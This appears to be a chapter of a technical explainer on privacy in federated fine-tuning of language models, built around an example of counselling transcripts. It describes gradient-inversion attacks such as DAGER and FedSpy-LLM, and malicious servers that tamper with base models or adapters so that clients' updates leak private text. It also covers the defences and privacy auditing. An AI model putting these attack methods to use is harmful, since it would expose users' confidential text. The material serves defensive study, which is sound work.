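A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. A linear layer multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights. During training, the software calculates an error signal for each token, which measures how changes in the layer's output would affect the loss. If the rows of Z are the tokens' embeddings and the rows of E are their error signals, the gradient for the layer's weights is

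G = ZᵀE.

*FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) bases its attack on this formula. Every column of G is a weighted sum of the embeddings. The server doesn't have the weights in that sum, but it has the model, which includes the embedding of every word in the vocabulary.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the training text is the single token "bipolar". Its embedding is (3, 1) and its error signal is (0.2, −0.5). The gradient is

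| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 3 × −0.5 = −1.5 |
| Row 2 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 × −0.5 = −0.5 |

In both columns, the upper number is three times the lower one. The embedding must therefore lie on the line through (0, 0) and (3, 1), whatever the error signal was. The server can measure how far each candidate word's embedding is from that line.

| Candidate | Embedding | Distance from the line |
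|---|---|---|
| bipolar | (3, 1) | 0 |
| anxiety | (1, 2) | 1.58 |
| asthma | (2, −2) | 2.53 |

Only "bipolar" fits. If the text had contained two tokens whose embeddings pointed in different directions, the columns would normally have spanned the whole plane, and every word would have passed the test.

Real embeddings have far more than two dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768, so the embeddings of a 30-token message span only a small part of the space, and the embedding of a word that isn't in the message is very unlikely to lie in that part.

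A LoRA adapter gives the server less information. The gradient for matrix A, which multiplies the layer's inputs, has only r rows, where r is the adapter's rank, and each row is one mixture of the embeddings. With a rank of 16, the server gets 16 mixtures from that matrix, which can be enough to identify the space spanned by the embeddings of up to 16 tokens. With more tokens, the mixtures cover only part of that space, and even a correct word can fail the test.

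### What a passive server can recover

A passive server follows the training procedure and analyzes the updates it receives. *DAGER* (2024) turned the test above into an attack on language models. The attack tests every word in the vocabulary against the first layer's gradient, combines the words that pass into possible sequences, and tests those sequences against the second layer's gradient.

This works best on models like GPT-2, in which each token's representation depends only on the tokens before it, so the attacker can build the text from left to right. In models like BERT, each representation depends on the tokens on both sides, and the number of sequences to check can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

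According to *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026), DAGER's main limitation under LoRA is that the batch must not contain more tokens than the adapter's rank. Ranks are usually between 1 and 64. Denise's 25-word message alone would exceed the limit at rank 16, though probably not at rank 64. In the paper's tests on 16-token texts, DAGER's recovery fell sharply once the rank was below 16.

Meerza and colleagues found that DAGER still recovered part of the text from updates that exceeded the limit, and that their own attack, FedSpy-LLM, usually recovered more. FedSpy-LLM searches for words whose gradient would match the client's, using the span of the embeddings to narrow the search. It then works out their order by adding them one at a time and comparing the gradient of each partial sentence with the client's.

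The researchers divided the data among 100 simulated clients and gave the server each client's gradient from a single batch. The table shows results for GPT-2 trained on clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap regardless of word order, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Batch size | What the client trained | DAGER | FedSpy-LLM |
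|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The model without an adapter | 90.2 | 88.1 |
| 4 | A LoRA-type adapter, rank 32 | 54.1 | 66.1 |
| 16 | The model without an adapter | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| 32 | The model without an adapter | 41.2 | 53.6 |
| 128 | The model without an adapter | 0.0 | 20.2 |

The score of 20.2 for a batch of 128 may come largely from common words. It fell to 7.6 when Meerza and colleagues counted pairs of consecutive words instead of single words. With small batches, the attack recovers much more than common words. In one example with BERT and a batch of four, it recovered almost all of a note about a newborn admitted to intensive care to check for sepsis, including most of the baby's surname.

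The pattern was similar for a larger model, Llama-2 7B. With short sentences and a batch of four, FedSpy-LLM scored 96.6 without an adapter and 55.7 with the LoRA-type one. The attack is affordable to run. The experiments on clinical notes with the same model and batch size took 14 hours on two data-centre GPUs.

### What a malicious server can recover

A malicious server can also alter the model it sends to clients to make their updates more revealing. The attack by Sami and colleagues alters both the base model and the adapter, so that the update contains individual words with very little mixing. It gets around the rank limit by collecting words from adapters in several layers.

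They tested the attack mainly on models that classify text. With RoBERTa-base, an improved version of BERT, and an adapter of rank 4, it recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly on all five datasets. With eight texts in a batch, it recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens on every dataset, and with 64 it recovered between 42% and 52%. The altered model is useless for its real task, so a clinic that tried it first would notice a problem. But the attack needs only one round, and training on phones usually runs unattended in the background.

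*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, which alters only an adapter attached to the embedding layer. During training, the adapter stores the traces of different texts separately, and the server can later turn them back into words. The rest of the model still behaves almost as usual. After 20 rounds of training on news articles, GPT-2's accuracy was between 84.2% and 84.5% with the attack, and between 83.6% and 85.3% without it.

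In the main experiment, ten clients each held 800 texts and took 16 training steps with batches of 50, using secure aggregation. Shi and colleagues attacked one client at a time and recovered between 53% and 80% of its texts, depending on the model, the data and the training method. Their abstract gives 59% to 79%, which leaves out the lowest result.

How accurately the attack recovered text depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model. With plain gradient steps, the attack recovered texts almost exactly. With AdamW, the usual choice for language models, it got many small words wrong, but the meaning often remained clear. For questions about medical records, using Llama 3.2 3B and AdamW, the attack recovered 72% of the texts, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.845 out of 1.

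The server also needs sample texts that resemble the client's data. When the server had only general question-and-answer text and the client's was medical, the recovery rate on GPT-2 fell to 25% with plain gradient steps and 47% with AdamW. The operator of a counselling federation could probably find more similar samples, since researchers have published counselling dialogues.

### When noise stops these attacks

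If Denise's clinic clips its update and adds full noise before sending it, the limits on membership inference and extraction apply to the server as well, even if the server is malicious. A malicious server may send a model altered to produce a large, revealing update, but the clinic still shortens that update to the clipping limit and adds the same amount of noise. If each client adds only part of the noise, the same proof applies as long as secure aggregation works and enough clients add their share.

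This protection depends on the software that runs on the client. If the app company writes the software for both the server and the phone, Denise has to trust that the phone does the clipping and adds the noise. Independent experts can check this if the company publishes its code and a way to confirm that phones run it.

Noise that is too small gives almost no protection, even if a paper describes it as differential privacy. Meerza and colleagues tested their attack on BERT with film reviews, a clipping limit of 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001. With these settings, the attack's score fell from 76.9 to 59.1. Under the conversion used for MindChat, the same settings correspond to an ε of about 450 million for a single update. Meerza and colleagues didn't test more noise because it damaged the model's accuracy.

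Tests by Sami and colleagues show why noise and clipping have to be used together. Their attack still recovered the text with high accuracy when they added noise with a standard deviation of up to 1, but it failed when they clipped the gradients to 1. Without clipping, the tampered model probably produces gradients so large that the noise makes little difference. But clipping alone doesn't guarantee protection, because scaling down a client's whole update leaves its direction unchanged, and the direction was enough to identify "bipolar" in the example above.

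### What secure aggregation leaves open without noise

Secure aggregation can guarantee that a server that follows the protocol learns nothing about the individual updates except their exact sum, but it does not limit what that sum reveals.

If four phones each take one training step on one message, the sum of their gradients equals the gradient for a batch of all four messages, apart from a constant factor. Meerza and colleagues did not test secure aggregation, but their results for batches of four should apply to this sum. With thousands of phones, the known passive attacks would recover much less. The server also wouldn't know which phone a recovered message came from, but this would do little to protect Denise, whose message begins with her full name.

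The server can also estimate one clinic's update by comparing sums. Suppose it runs a round with all twenty clinics, then repeats it from the same starting adapter without Denise's clinic. The difference between the two totals is her clinic's update, apart from any randomness in training. Adding noise to each total would limit what this comparison reveals, and the privacy budget would have to include both rounds.

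A malicious server can isolate a client more easily by sending different models to different clients. Sami and colleagues sent the target client a tampered adapter and sent every other client one that produced zero gradients, so the sum contained only the target's data. The attack recovered every token of the 16-token texts and about 80% of the tokens of 32-token texts. The results were the same with 25 clients as with 100, so a larger federation gave no extra protection.

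The clients could prevent this by comparing cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, to check that they all received the same model. This would only partly protect against the attack by Shi and colleagues. If every client received the same tampered adapter, the server could still recover texts from the group, but could no longer link each text to a client.

Secure aggregation also does nothing about text that someone can extract from the finished model.

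### Verified models and attested hardware

Clinics can use the same kind of hash to check that their base model is the one its publisher released. The attack by Sami and colleagues needs an altered base model, so this check would stop the published version of the attack. The check can show that nobody changed the file after its release, but not that the publisher is honest.

It also wouldn't stop the attack by Shi and colleagues, which doesn't change the base model. The adapter changes in every round, so the clinics can't compare it with a fixed public copy. But they could block this particular design by using software that accepts only LoRA adapters of an agreed shape, in agreed layers. The tampered part of the attack does not work as a LoRA matrix, because the low rank destroys too much of the stored information. Shi and colleagues also suggest auditing adapters for signs of tampering,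 such as many identical rows. An attacker could try to hide these signs, but Shi and colleagues expect that this would make the attack less effective.

Attested hardware lets the server add the noise without its operator seeing the updates. The processor runs the aggregation program in a protected area of memory and signs a statement that identifies the program. Each client checks the signature, then encrypts its update so that only this program can read it. The program clips and sums the updates, adds the noise, and releases only the result. It adds the same amount of noise as an ordinary server would, so with twenty clinics, each number in the average would have noise of 0.25, compared with 1.12 if each client added the full noise itself.

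The signature identifies the program, but someone still has to inspect the code to check that it doesn't store updates or leave out the noise. The protection against the operator also depends on the hardware, although the mathematical guarantee for the released result does not. A flaw in the chip could expose the updates, and so could indirect clues such as the program's timing or its pattern of memory use.

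### Larger batches, more local steps and masked gradients

Some other defences make the known attacks harder without limiting what a better attack could recover.

Larger batches mix more words into each gradient. In the tests on clinical notes, this greatly reduced what a passive server could recover. But a phone with only three short messages can't form a large batch, so people with the least data may be the most exposed. Large batches also protect much less against a malicious server, as the results with 50 and 64 texts show.

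Taking several local steps before sending an update has a similar effect. DAGER and FedSpy-LLM were designed for a gradient from a single batch. If a clinic takes 16 steps and sends only the total change, the server receives a mixture of 16 gradients, each calculated on a slightly different version of the model. That should make passive attacks harder, but Shi and colleagues recovered most of the target's texts in most of their tests after 16 steps.

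Pruning, which removes small values from the gradient, is even less reliable. When Sami and colleagues zeroed up to 99% of the gradient's values, their attack worked as well as before.

*AEGIS* (2026) proposes a more targeted defence against passive servers. It stops training the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, so their gradients are zero. It also adds noise to the gradients for the embeddings and the other large layers. In tests on eleven models, DAGER's ROUGE-1 score was above 90 in most cases without the defence. With the defence, the detailed results for the nine GPT-style models range from 2 to 9, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 0.5. The models remained about as useful as before, and GPT-2-XL became slightly better at predicting text.

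The paper proves that the attention gradients are exactly zero, so they reveal nothing, and that the server can no longer tell which words were present just by checking which embedding gradients are non-zero. For the remaining layers, it proves how much noise the gradients contain on average, but the claim that this noise stops attacks rests on experiments. In one test on the smallest GPT-2, an attack aimed at those layers scored 26.5 with the full defence and 36.2 without it. A stricter setting that sent only noise for those layers reduced the score to 3 or less.

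None of this amounts to differential privacy. AEGIS bases its noise level on the size of the client's own gradient and has no fixed clipping limit, so one can't calculate an ε for it. The clinics would also have to change their training setup, because LoRA adapters usually sit in the attention layers and would have nothing to learn if the clinics stopped training those layers.

An older attack called GRAB, which searches for text with a matching gradient, still partly worked. AEGIS reduced GRAB's score from 66.0 to 28.3 on film reviews, but only from 53.3 to 46.3 on encyclopaedia text. On dialogue, the closest of the three to counselling sessions, the score rose from 38.8 to 52.6, but that test used only three sentences, so the rise may well be due to chance.

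## Whose privacy is counted: records, people, institutions and third parties

Even when the noise is large enough and nobody sees an update without it, a privacy guarantee covers only what the developer chose to count as one unit. That unit is the clinic for the twenty clinics and the phone for the counselling app. A developer could also count single messages or conversations, which takes much less noise but protects Denise much less. None of these choices counts Colm, whose drinking she describes, as a unit.

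### Four units for the same transcripts

Suppose each clinic has 100 patients, with 50 sessions per patient and 30 messages per session, for a total of 3 million messages across all clinics. Whichever unit the clinics choose, they compute one update per unit, clip each update to a length of 1, add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the sum, and divide by the number of units. For the same number of rounds, every choice of unit then gives the same ε. The last column is for the small adapter with 65,536 numbers, whose average update has a length of at most 1.

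| Unit | Number of units | What the guarantee covers for Denise | Noise in each number of the average | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 3,000,000 | The message with her diagnosis, but not the counsellor's reply that repeats it | 0.0000017 | 0.0004 |
| Conversation | 100,000 | The third session, including the reply, but not her other 49 sessions | 0.00005 | 0.013 |
| Person | 2,000 | All 50 of her sessions | 0.0025 | 0.64 |
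| Clinic | 20 | Her sessions and everything else the clinic holds | 0.25 | 64 |

A clinic-level guarantee covers Denise if she has been to only one clinic in the federation, because any change to her sessions then changes only that clinic's data. Her own ε is about double the stated figure, since the clinic would still take part without her sessions. This kind of guarantee takes 100 times as much noise as protecting patients individually, because it also hides facts about a whole clinic, such as which language most of its patients speak.

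A conversation-level guarantee weakens quickly for someone with many conversations. Suppose the clinics apply the guarantee to each session and add ten times as much noise as in the table. Over 25 rounds, ε for one session is about 0.34, and an attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate can detect any single session at most 1.3% of the time. But if all 50 of Denise's sessions push the model in the same direction, they move it 50 times as far as one session would, and the attacker could detect her up to 99.6% of the time at the same false-alarm rate.

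*Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) explains that a developer needs K times as much noise to give a person with K records the protection that one record had. The usual alternative is to keep only one randomly chosen record per person, which biases the data. It would also discard 49 of Denise's 50 sessions.

Researchers who analyse AI chats often apply the privacy guarantee to single conversations rather than to whole users. *Urania* (2025), a system that summarises how people use chatbots, does this and leaves protecting whole users as an open problem. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of AI image generation, also protects single conversations, but its total ε is at most 0.04, with a δ of zero. Even someone with 50 conversations in that study would have an ε of at most 2, so a small enough ε can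 make up for a guarantee that covers only single conversations.

Companies may say "user-level" when they mean "device-level", according to one expert interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), which proposes a privacy label. If Denise uses the app on a phone and a tablet, the two devices would count as separate users under a device-level guarantee.

### Recognising a person from other writing

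A person's texts resemble one another, so a model can reveal that someone was in its training data even to an attacker who has none of the training texts. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2024), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, call this user inference. The attacker collects m texts by the person and computes

T = (1/m) × Σ ln(p(fine-tuned)/p(base)),

where each p is the probability that a model gives to one whole text. If T exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the person's writing was in the training data. With a single text, this is a standard membership inference score. Averaging over several texts reveals whether the model has adapted to the person's style and subjects.

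Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small open model with 125 million parameters, on three collections of texts. They set aside a tenth of each person's texts for the attacker.

| Collection | Number of "users" | Median texts per user | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails from the energy company Enron | 136 senders | 279 | 0.88 |
| News articles | 2,839 websites | 87 | 0.66 |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 accounts | 144 | 0.56 |

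With a single email, the attack reached an AUC of 0.73 on the Enron collection. But the attacker's texts always came from the same collection as the training data, so the experiments don't show whether an attacker could learn from Denise's orders to her pharmacy's suppliers that she was in counselling.

The most exposed people are those who contribute a large share of the data or write unlike everyone else. In an idealised analysis with unlimited samples, Kandpal and colleagues show that the score is at most α × χ², where α is the person's share of the training data and χ² measures how far their writing differs from everyone else's. Both factors help explain the high AUC for the emails, which came from few senders and contained names and signatures.

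A habitual phrase also makes a user easier to detect. When the researchers inserted the same ten tokens into every comment by an artificial Reddit user, the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. For the news articles, five repeated tokens raised it from 0.63 to 0.69. If Denise opens every session with "Denise Halloran here again", she is repeating a phrase of about that length.

Several common precautions helped little. Clipping the gradient of each text had no effect, because the artificial users' gradients were no larger than other people's. Stopping early didn't help much either, since the attack on the news articles reached 95% of its final AUC after 5% of the training. Removing duplicate articles lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.59. Limiting the amount of text per user worked much better. For artificial users in the news collection, the AUC fell from 0.77 with 100 articles each to nearly 0.5 with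 five. But a clinic with few patients can't discard that much of their text and still train a useful model.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained on the Enron emails with differential privacy, counting each email as one unit.

| | ε = 2 per email | ε = 32 per email | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.647 | 0.679 | 0.881 |
| Detected at 5% false alarms | 11.8% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Detected at 1% false alarms | 8.8% | 10.3% | 4.4% |

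The protection was partial. At the strictest false-alarm rate, detection rose from 4.4% to 8.8%, but this is weak evidence of harm because the percentages fit a group of 68 people, which would mean an increase from three people to six. The AUC was nearly the same at ε = 2 as at ε = 32, so much of the protection may have come from the models learning less overall. Ordinary training exceeded the ε = 32 model's accuracy within a third of one pass over the data.

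The guarantee itself gave the senders almost no protection. For 279 emails at ε = 2 each, simple addition gives a total ε of 558. If the unit of privacy is a person rather than an email, ε limits user inference just as it limits membership inference.

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues wrote that user-level training did not yet scale to large language models, but researchers at Google have since applied it to models with hundreds of millions of parameters. Attacks have also improved. Ilić and colleagues concluded from their attack on single texts that fine-tuned models are substantially riskier than people had understood. User inference averages a score for single texts, so a better score might strengthen it too. However, Ilić and colleagues tested their attack on exact training texts, not on other writing by the same person.

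### A secret that several clients hold

Using a whole person or phone as the unit of privacy protects what each one contributes, but several phones may hold information about the same family matter. Suppose Colm's sister, brother, adult son and colleague also use the counselling app and discuss his drinking. Including Denise's phone, five clients would then hold information about it.

To find the combined guarantee, one can remove the five phones from the training data one at a time and apply the definition at each step. For k clients, this gives the group rule:

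Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) × δ.

A secret held by k clients therefore has a guarantee of kε, with a δ that grows faster than k. The table assumes an ε of 1 and a δ of 1 in 100,000 for each client. Its last column ignores δ and gives the highest suspicion an attacker can reach from a starting suspicion of 10%.

| Clients with the secret | Odds factor, e^(kε) | Combined δ | Highest suspicion |
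|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.004% | 45% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.011% | 69% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.086% | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 13% | 99.96% |

With one phone, seeing the model can multiply an observer's odds that Colm drinks by at most 2.7. With five, the limit is 148. These figures compare a model trained on all five phones with a model trained on none of them. If the baseline were a model trained on the same five people's phones with no mention of Colm, each step would replace a phone's data instead of removing it, and the combined ε could be twice as large.

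Developers can easily underestimate how much δ grows when one person contributes several records. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data, suggests protecting someone with x records by dividing both ε and δ by x. For five records and a per-record ε of 1, the general group privacy rule requires dividing δ by about 86 rather than 5.

For training with Gaussian noise, the group rule greatly overstates the risk. Five clients can shift the result at most five times as far as one client can, and the bell-curve formula gives an exact limit on detection for a shift of that size. If one phone has an ε of 1 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect it at most 2.0% of the time. For the group of five, the limit is 16%, whereas the combined ε and δ alone would allow 99%. The limit for Colm is still about eight times what it would be if only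 Denise had mentioned him.

### People who are nobody's client

Colm has never installed the app, so he can't decline to take part or delete his data. His protection depends on how many clients mention him, and neither he nor the developer knows that number. A child whose mother, father and teacher each talk to the app about her is in the same position.

Larger units can help such people. If everyone who mentions Colm goes to the same clinic, a clinic-level guarantee covers all of their sessions as one unit. A person-level guarantee would count each of those patients separately, though it would protect the patients themselves with much less noise.

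A developer could instead count everyone a text concerns. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) developed this approach, the multi-attribution model, in *It's My Data Too*. In their example, Alice emails Bob to say she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If the developer assigns the email only to Alice, the guarantee for Bob doesn't cover it. Under the multi-attribution model, the developer assigns it to both of them.

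Their definition, fixed-graph differential privacy, starts from a list of which people each text concerns. Two datasets are neighbours if they have the same list but differ in any or all of the texts that concern one person. Training on either dataset must produce any given model with nearly the same probability. Replacing every email Bob ever sent or received with different text would therefore hardly affect the model.

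Enforcing the guarantee requires limiting how many texts concern any one person. This is hard when texts concern several people, because removing one of Denise's texts about Colm also lowers his total. Finding the largest selection of texts within the limit is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Ganesh and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm. It sorts the texts by how many people they concern, fewest first, and keeps a text only if none of those people has reached the limit, which is one text per person in this example.

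| Text, in sorted order | Whom it concerns | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Denise describes her sleep | Denise | Yes |
| Denise describes Colm's drinking | Denise, Colm | No, Denise has reached the limit |
| Colm's sister describes his drinking | Sister, Colm | Yes |
| Denise describes Colm arguing with their son | Denise, Colm, son | No, Denise and Colm have reached the limit |

Training then uses only the two remaining texts. Changing everything written about Colm now changes only one of them, so the noise has to hide the influence of a single text.

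The researchers tested the method on abstracts of scientific papers, treating each abstract as data about its authors. With a limit of two abstracts per author, the algorithm kept 370,019 of about 1.7 million, or 22%. The best possible selection contained about 1% more, so the limit, rather than the algorithm's greedy shortcut, caused most of the loss.

The selection was also biased towards papers with few authors. A small language model trained on this selection did noticeably worse than one trained with the same noise on a random selection of the same size. The difference was about as large as the effect of dividing ε by 1.4 or more. In counselling data, the algorithm would discard sessions about family conflict before sessions in which patients talk only about themselves.

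*Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method for very large datasets, which many computers can run in parallel. In each round, software proposes some texts on behalf of each person who is below the limit, without consulting people like Colm. The algorithm keeps a text only if it was proposed on behalf of everyone it concerns.

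### Hiding who appears in whose conversations

Fixed-graph privacy protects the contents of the texts but treats the list of people as fixed, so it doesn't guarantee hiding the fact that Denise talks about Colm. Ganesh and colleagues thought realistic attacks exploiting this gap were quite unlikely, because their algorithm chooses texts without using their contents and then trains without using the list.

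Bobocea and Smith (2026), in *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent*, describe a case where the gap would matter. If a messaging company trains a model to predict which users talk to each other, the model could give higher scores to pairs it saw in training and so reveal a person's contacts. This could happen even if every message contained the same public text. A counselling model doesn't directly predict who talks to whom, but it might still learn which names occur together.

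Bobocea and Smith built the first practical training method that also hides a person's connections, a guarantee called node privacy. At every step, the method makes a new selection of texts for each number in a transformed version of the gradient, so that adding or removing one person can change each total only by a fixed amount. Discarding texts until everyone is below a limit doesn't provide node privacy, because adding one person can change which texts about other people remain.

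Their models were about as accurate as models with fixed-graph privacy on two collections, one of Wikipedia users' comments on candidates for administrator and one of Reddit comments. The extra protection mainly slowed training. A model with 27,017 parameters took about five hours to train on the Reddit data instead of nine minutes. Even the small adapter in the clinics' example has more than twice as many parameters, and a realistic one has millions. The method also handles only texts that concern exactly two people, so it could not process Denise's account of Colm and their son.

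### When nobody knows whom a text concerns

All of these methods need a reliable list of the people each text concerns. Researchers like to use emails as examples because they have sender and recipient fields, but those fields don't name the people an email discusses. If Denise writes to a friend about Colm, the header lists Denise and the friend but not Colm.

In counselling, the participants in a session are a poor guide to whose privacy to count. If counsellors are counted, with a limit of two texts per person, the clinic can train on at most two of each counsellor's sessions. The clinic would have to leave counsellors out of the count and look for the people their patients mention. Software would need to work out that "Colm", "my husband" and "he" in Denise's sessions are the same man as "my brother" in his sister's sessions. To do this across clinics, someone would have to build a register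 of everyone patients discuss, and that register would be at least as sensitive as the transcripts.

*Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers often can't reliably group text by person. One person may post from several accounts, and one account may describe several people. Attackers also try to work out which passages concern the same person, and they may find connections that the developer missed. The paper still recommends a privacy budget for each person where reliable identifiers exist.

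They illustrate the danger with two secrets, each with two possible values, which differ 98% of the time. A program adds noise to each secret separately. Either noisy value alone changes an attacker's odds about the first secret by a factor of about 2.6, which is within the limit for ε = 1. Both together can change the odds by a factor of about 6.3, which exceeds the limit. The group rule allows nearly the same change, a factor of up to 6.6 for two such values, but a developer can apply it only after noticing that the values are related.

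One alternative is to train attack models on the noisy text and increase the noise until large leaks become rare. This doesn't require a list of people, but the result depends on how good the attack models are.

Another possibility is to protect particular secrets instead of people. In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) let a company list its secrets and the files that contain them, and set a limit on how likely an attacker is to reconstruct each one. Colm's drinking could be on such a list. But the researchers designed the method for companies that train on their own data, and they say that data such as patients' records often ethically or legally requires the stronger protection of differential privacy. They also think the hardest part may be identifying the secrets and the files that contain them.

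### Shared secrets and general patterns

Some researchers see a deeper problem with correlated data, in which one person's information also affects other people's records. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) repeats an example about Bob, who is in a medical database. The database contains 30,000 cancer patients if Bob's sensitive attribute is 3, and 40,000 if it is 4. An analyst publishes the number of cancer patients with enough noise for an ε of 0.1. The noise is typically around 10, so anyone who knows how the count depends on Bob's attribute can divide the published number by 10,000, round it, and learn the attribute.

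Saeidian and colleagues prove that a differentially private procedure can leak almost as much about someone's record as publishing the record unchanged. They measure leakage by how much a result helps an attacker guess a secret. The proof relies on a specially constructed database, so it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning leaks this much. When the records are independent, the same measure agrees with differential privacy.

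Defenders of differential privacy can reply that it was never meant to hide what many people's data reveal. Bob is in the same position as the smoker whose insurer raised her premiums. Removing his record changes the count by at most one, and the attacker would reach the same conclusion without it. This is a sound defence of the definition, but it doesn't help Colm, because he had no record to withhold.

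A useful test for someone like Colm is how many clients a developer would have to remove before the model lost the information. Colm's drinking disappears from the data once the five phones are removed, and the model doesn't need it to draft good replies. A general pattern, such as the link between sleep and bipolar disorder in the earlier example, would remain after removing any five people.

The definition alone doesn't separate the two cases, because it applies to a number of clients regardless of what they wrote. But a developer can choose a group size to protect. Giving any five phones together the guarantee that one phone had before takes five times as much noise. In the earlier example with 20,000 phones, this would raise the length of the noise in each round from 0.064 to 0.32, still well below the maximum length of the average update. With twenty clinics, it would rise from 64 to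 320. It would therefore be practical for the app's developer to protect a secret that Colm's family told on five phones, while the clinics would have trouble protecting even one that stayed within a single clinic.

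## How much private fine-tuning reduces leakage in tests, and what it costs

A developer can prove a limit on leakage, and can also measure leakage by attacking the finished model. Researchers who do this usually find that private training stops most of their attacks, even at values of ε where the guarantee is very weak. Private training also makes the model less useful, probably more so for some people than for others.

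### Proofs limit leakage from above, attacks from below

If a proof gives ε = 4 for a training procedure, the true value is at most 4. If an attack on that procedure also succeeds more often than ε = 1.8 would allow, the true value is between 1.8 and 4.

Kamath (2024), in *NeurIPS 2023 Outstanding Paper*, explains how to compare the lower limit on ε from an attack with the upper limit from a proof. If the two limits are equal, neither can be improved. If the attack gives a higher ε than the proof, the proof or the software contains a mistake. If the attack gives a very low ε, a better attack might still give a higher one.

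One correct guess could be luck, so testers need many trials, and for a long time each trial required training another model. Kamath mentions researchers who trained 250,000 small models to check one published method and found an error in its privacy proof. They admitted that 1,000 would have been enough, but even 1,000 is far too many large language models to train.

### Auditing with planted records

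Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to get many trials from a single training run:

1. The auditor writes a set of artificial records and tosses a coin for each one, to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The developer trains the model once, on the real data and the chosen records.
3. The auditor gives every artificial record a score, such as how far fine-tuning lowered the model's loss on it.
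4. The auditor guesses that the records with the highest scores were in the training data and those with the lowest were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and converts the count into a minimum ε.

As with membership inference, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) if δ is negligible. Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor's chance of reaching a given number of correct guesses is no higher than the chance of getting at least that many heads by tossing a coin with that bias once per guess.

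Suppose an auditor plants invented counselling messages, makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. Taken at face value, a 90% success rate means an ε of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. To allow for luck, the auditor finds the lowest success probability that would produce 90 or more correct guesses 5% of the time. This is about 83.6%, so with 95% confidence ε is at least ln(0.836/0.164), or about 1.6. If the developer had advertised ε = 1, that claim would almost certainly be false, because a result this good would occur less than once in 5,000 audits if it were true.

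With 900 correct guesses out of 1,000, the minimum would rise to about 2.0, because chance affects a larger sample less. With 60 out of 100, it would be only 0.05. That result could come from a very private model or from a poor attack.

Steinke and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier whose ε was proven to be at most 4, using an auditor who could see the model at every step of training. They found that ε was at least 1.8. Planting the records reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%. Part of the gap between 1.8 and 4 may come from auditing with a single training run. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* identifies interference between the planted records as the main obstacle to tighter estimates, since each record's effect on the model makes the others' effects harder to detect.

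The planted records have to match the privacy unit, so an auditor testing a client-level guarantee has to plant whole clients, such as phones or clinics, each with its own invented conversations. A developer with 10,000 phones could easily create 100 simulated ones and train on about half of them. If a developer with twenty clinics did the same, the roughly fifty invented clinics in training would outnumber the real ones.

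### The choice of planted records can decide the result

A planted record should be unusual enough to leave a recognisable trace in the model, but a small LoRA adapter may not be able to learn a string of random words. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write realistic office emails at a high temperature, which makes it choose less likely words. The emails were odd but still readable. The best temperature depended on the adapter's rank. At rank 4, the model most easily memorised text close to its usual style, while at rank 64 it could memorise stranger text.

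They then fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on the Enron emails. They clipped each email's gradient but used a noise multiplier of only 1/256. In the earlier example with 25 rounds, √T/z, the single number that describes the strength of the guarantee, was 1. Here the corresponding number was about 13,000, or about 570 under less pessimistic assumptions, so the guarantee was too weak to rule anything out.

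Mitchell and colleagues treated leakage as worrying if an attack could detect 75% of the planted records at a false-alarm rate of 25%. Only the new kind of planted record exceeded that level, while the older kinds, which included real emails, random words and templates filled with personal details, all stayed below it. An auditor using any of the older kinds would have passed a model with practically no privacy guarantee.

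By planting the same record several times, an auditor could also estimate how well private training protects a secret that appears in several people's data. Five copies would test a case like Colm's drinking, which is mentioned on five phones. Because the text is invented, repeating it puts no real person at greater risk.

### What attacks find after private fine-tuning

*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (Du, Liu and Cao, 2025) compares four ways of fine-tuning GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL. Two are full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 8. The other two, prefix-tuning and P-tuning, leave the model's weights unchanged. Prefix-tuning adds trainable vectors at every layer, and P-tuning learns a prompt made of vectors rather than words.

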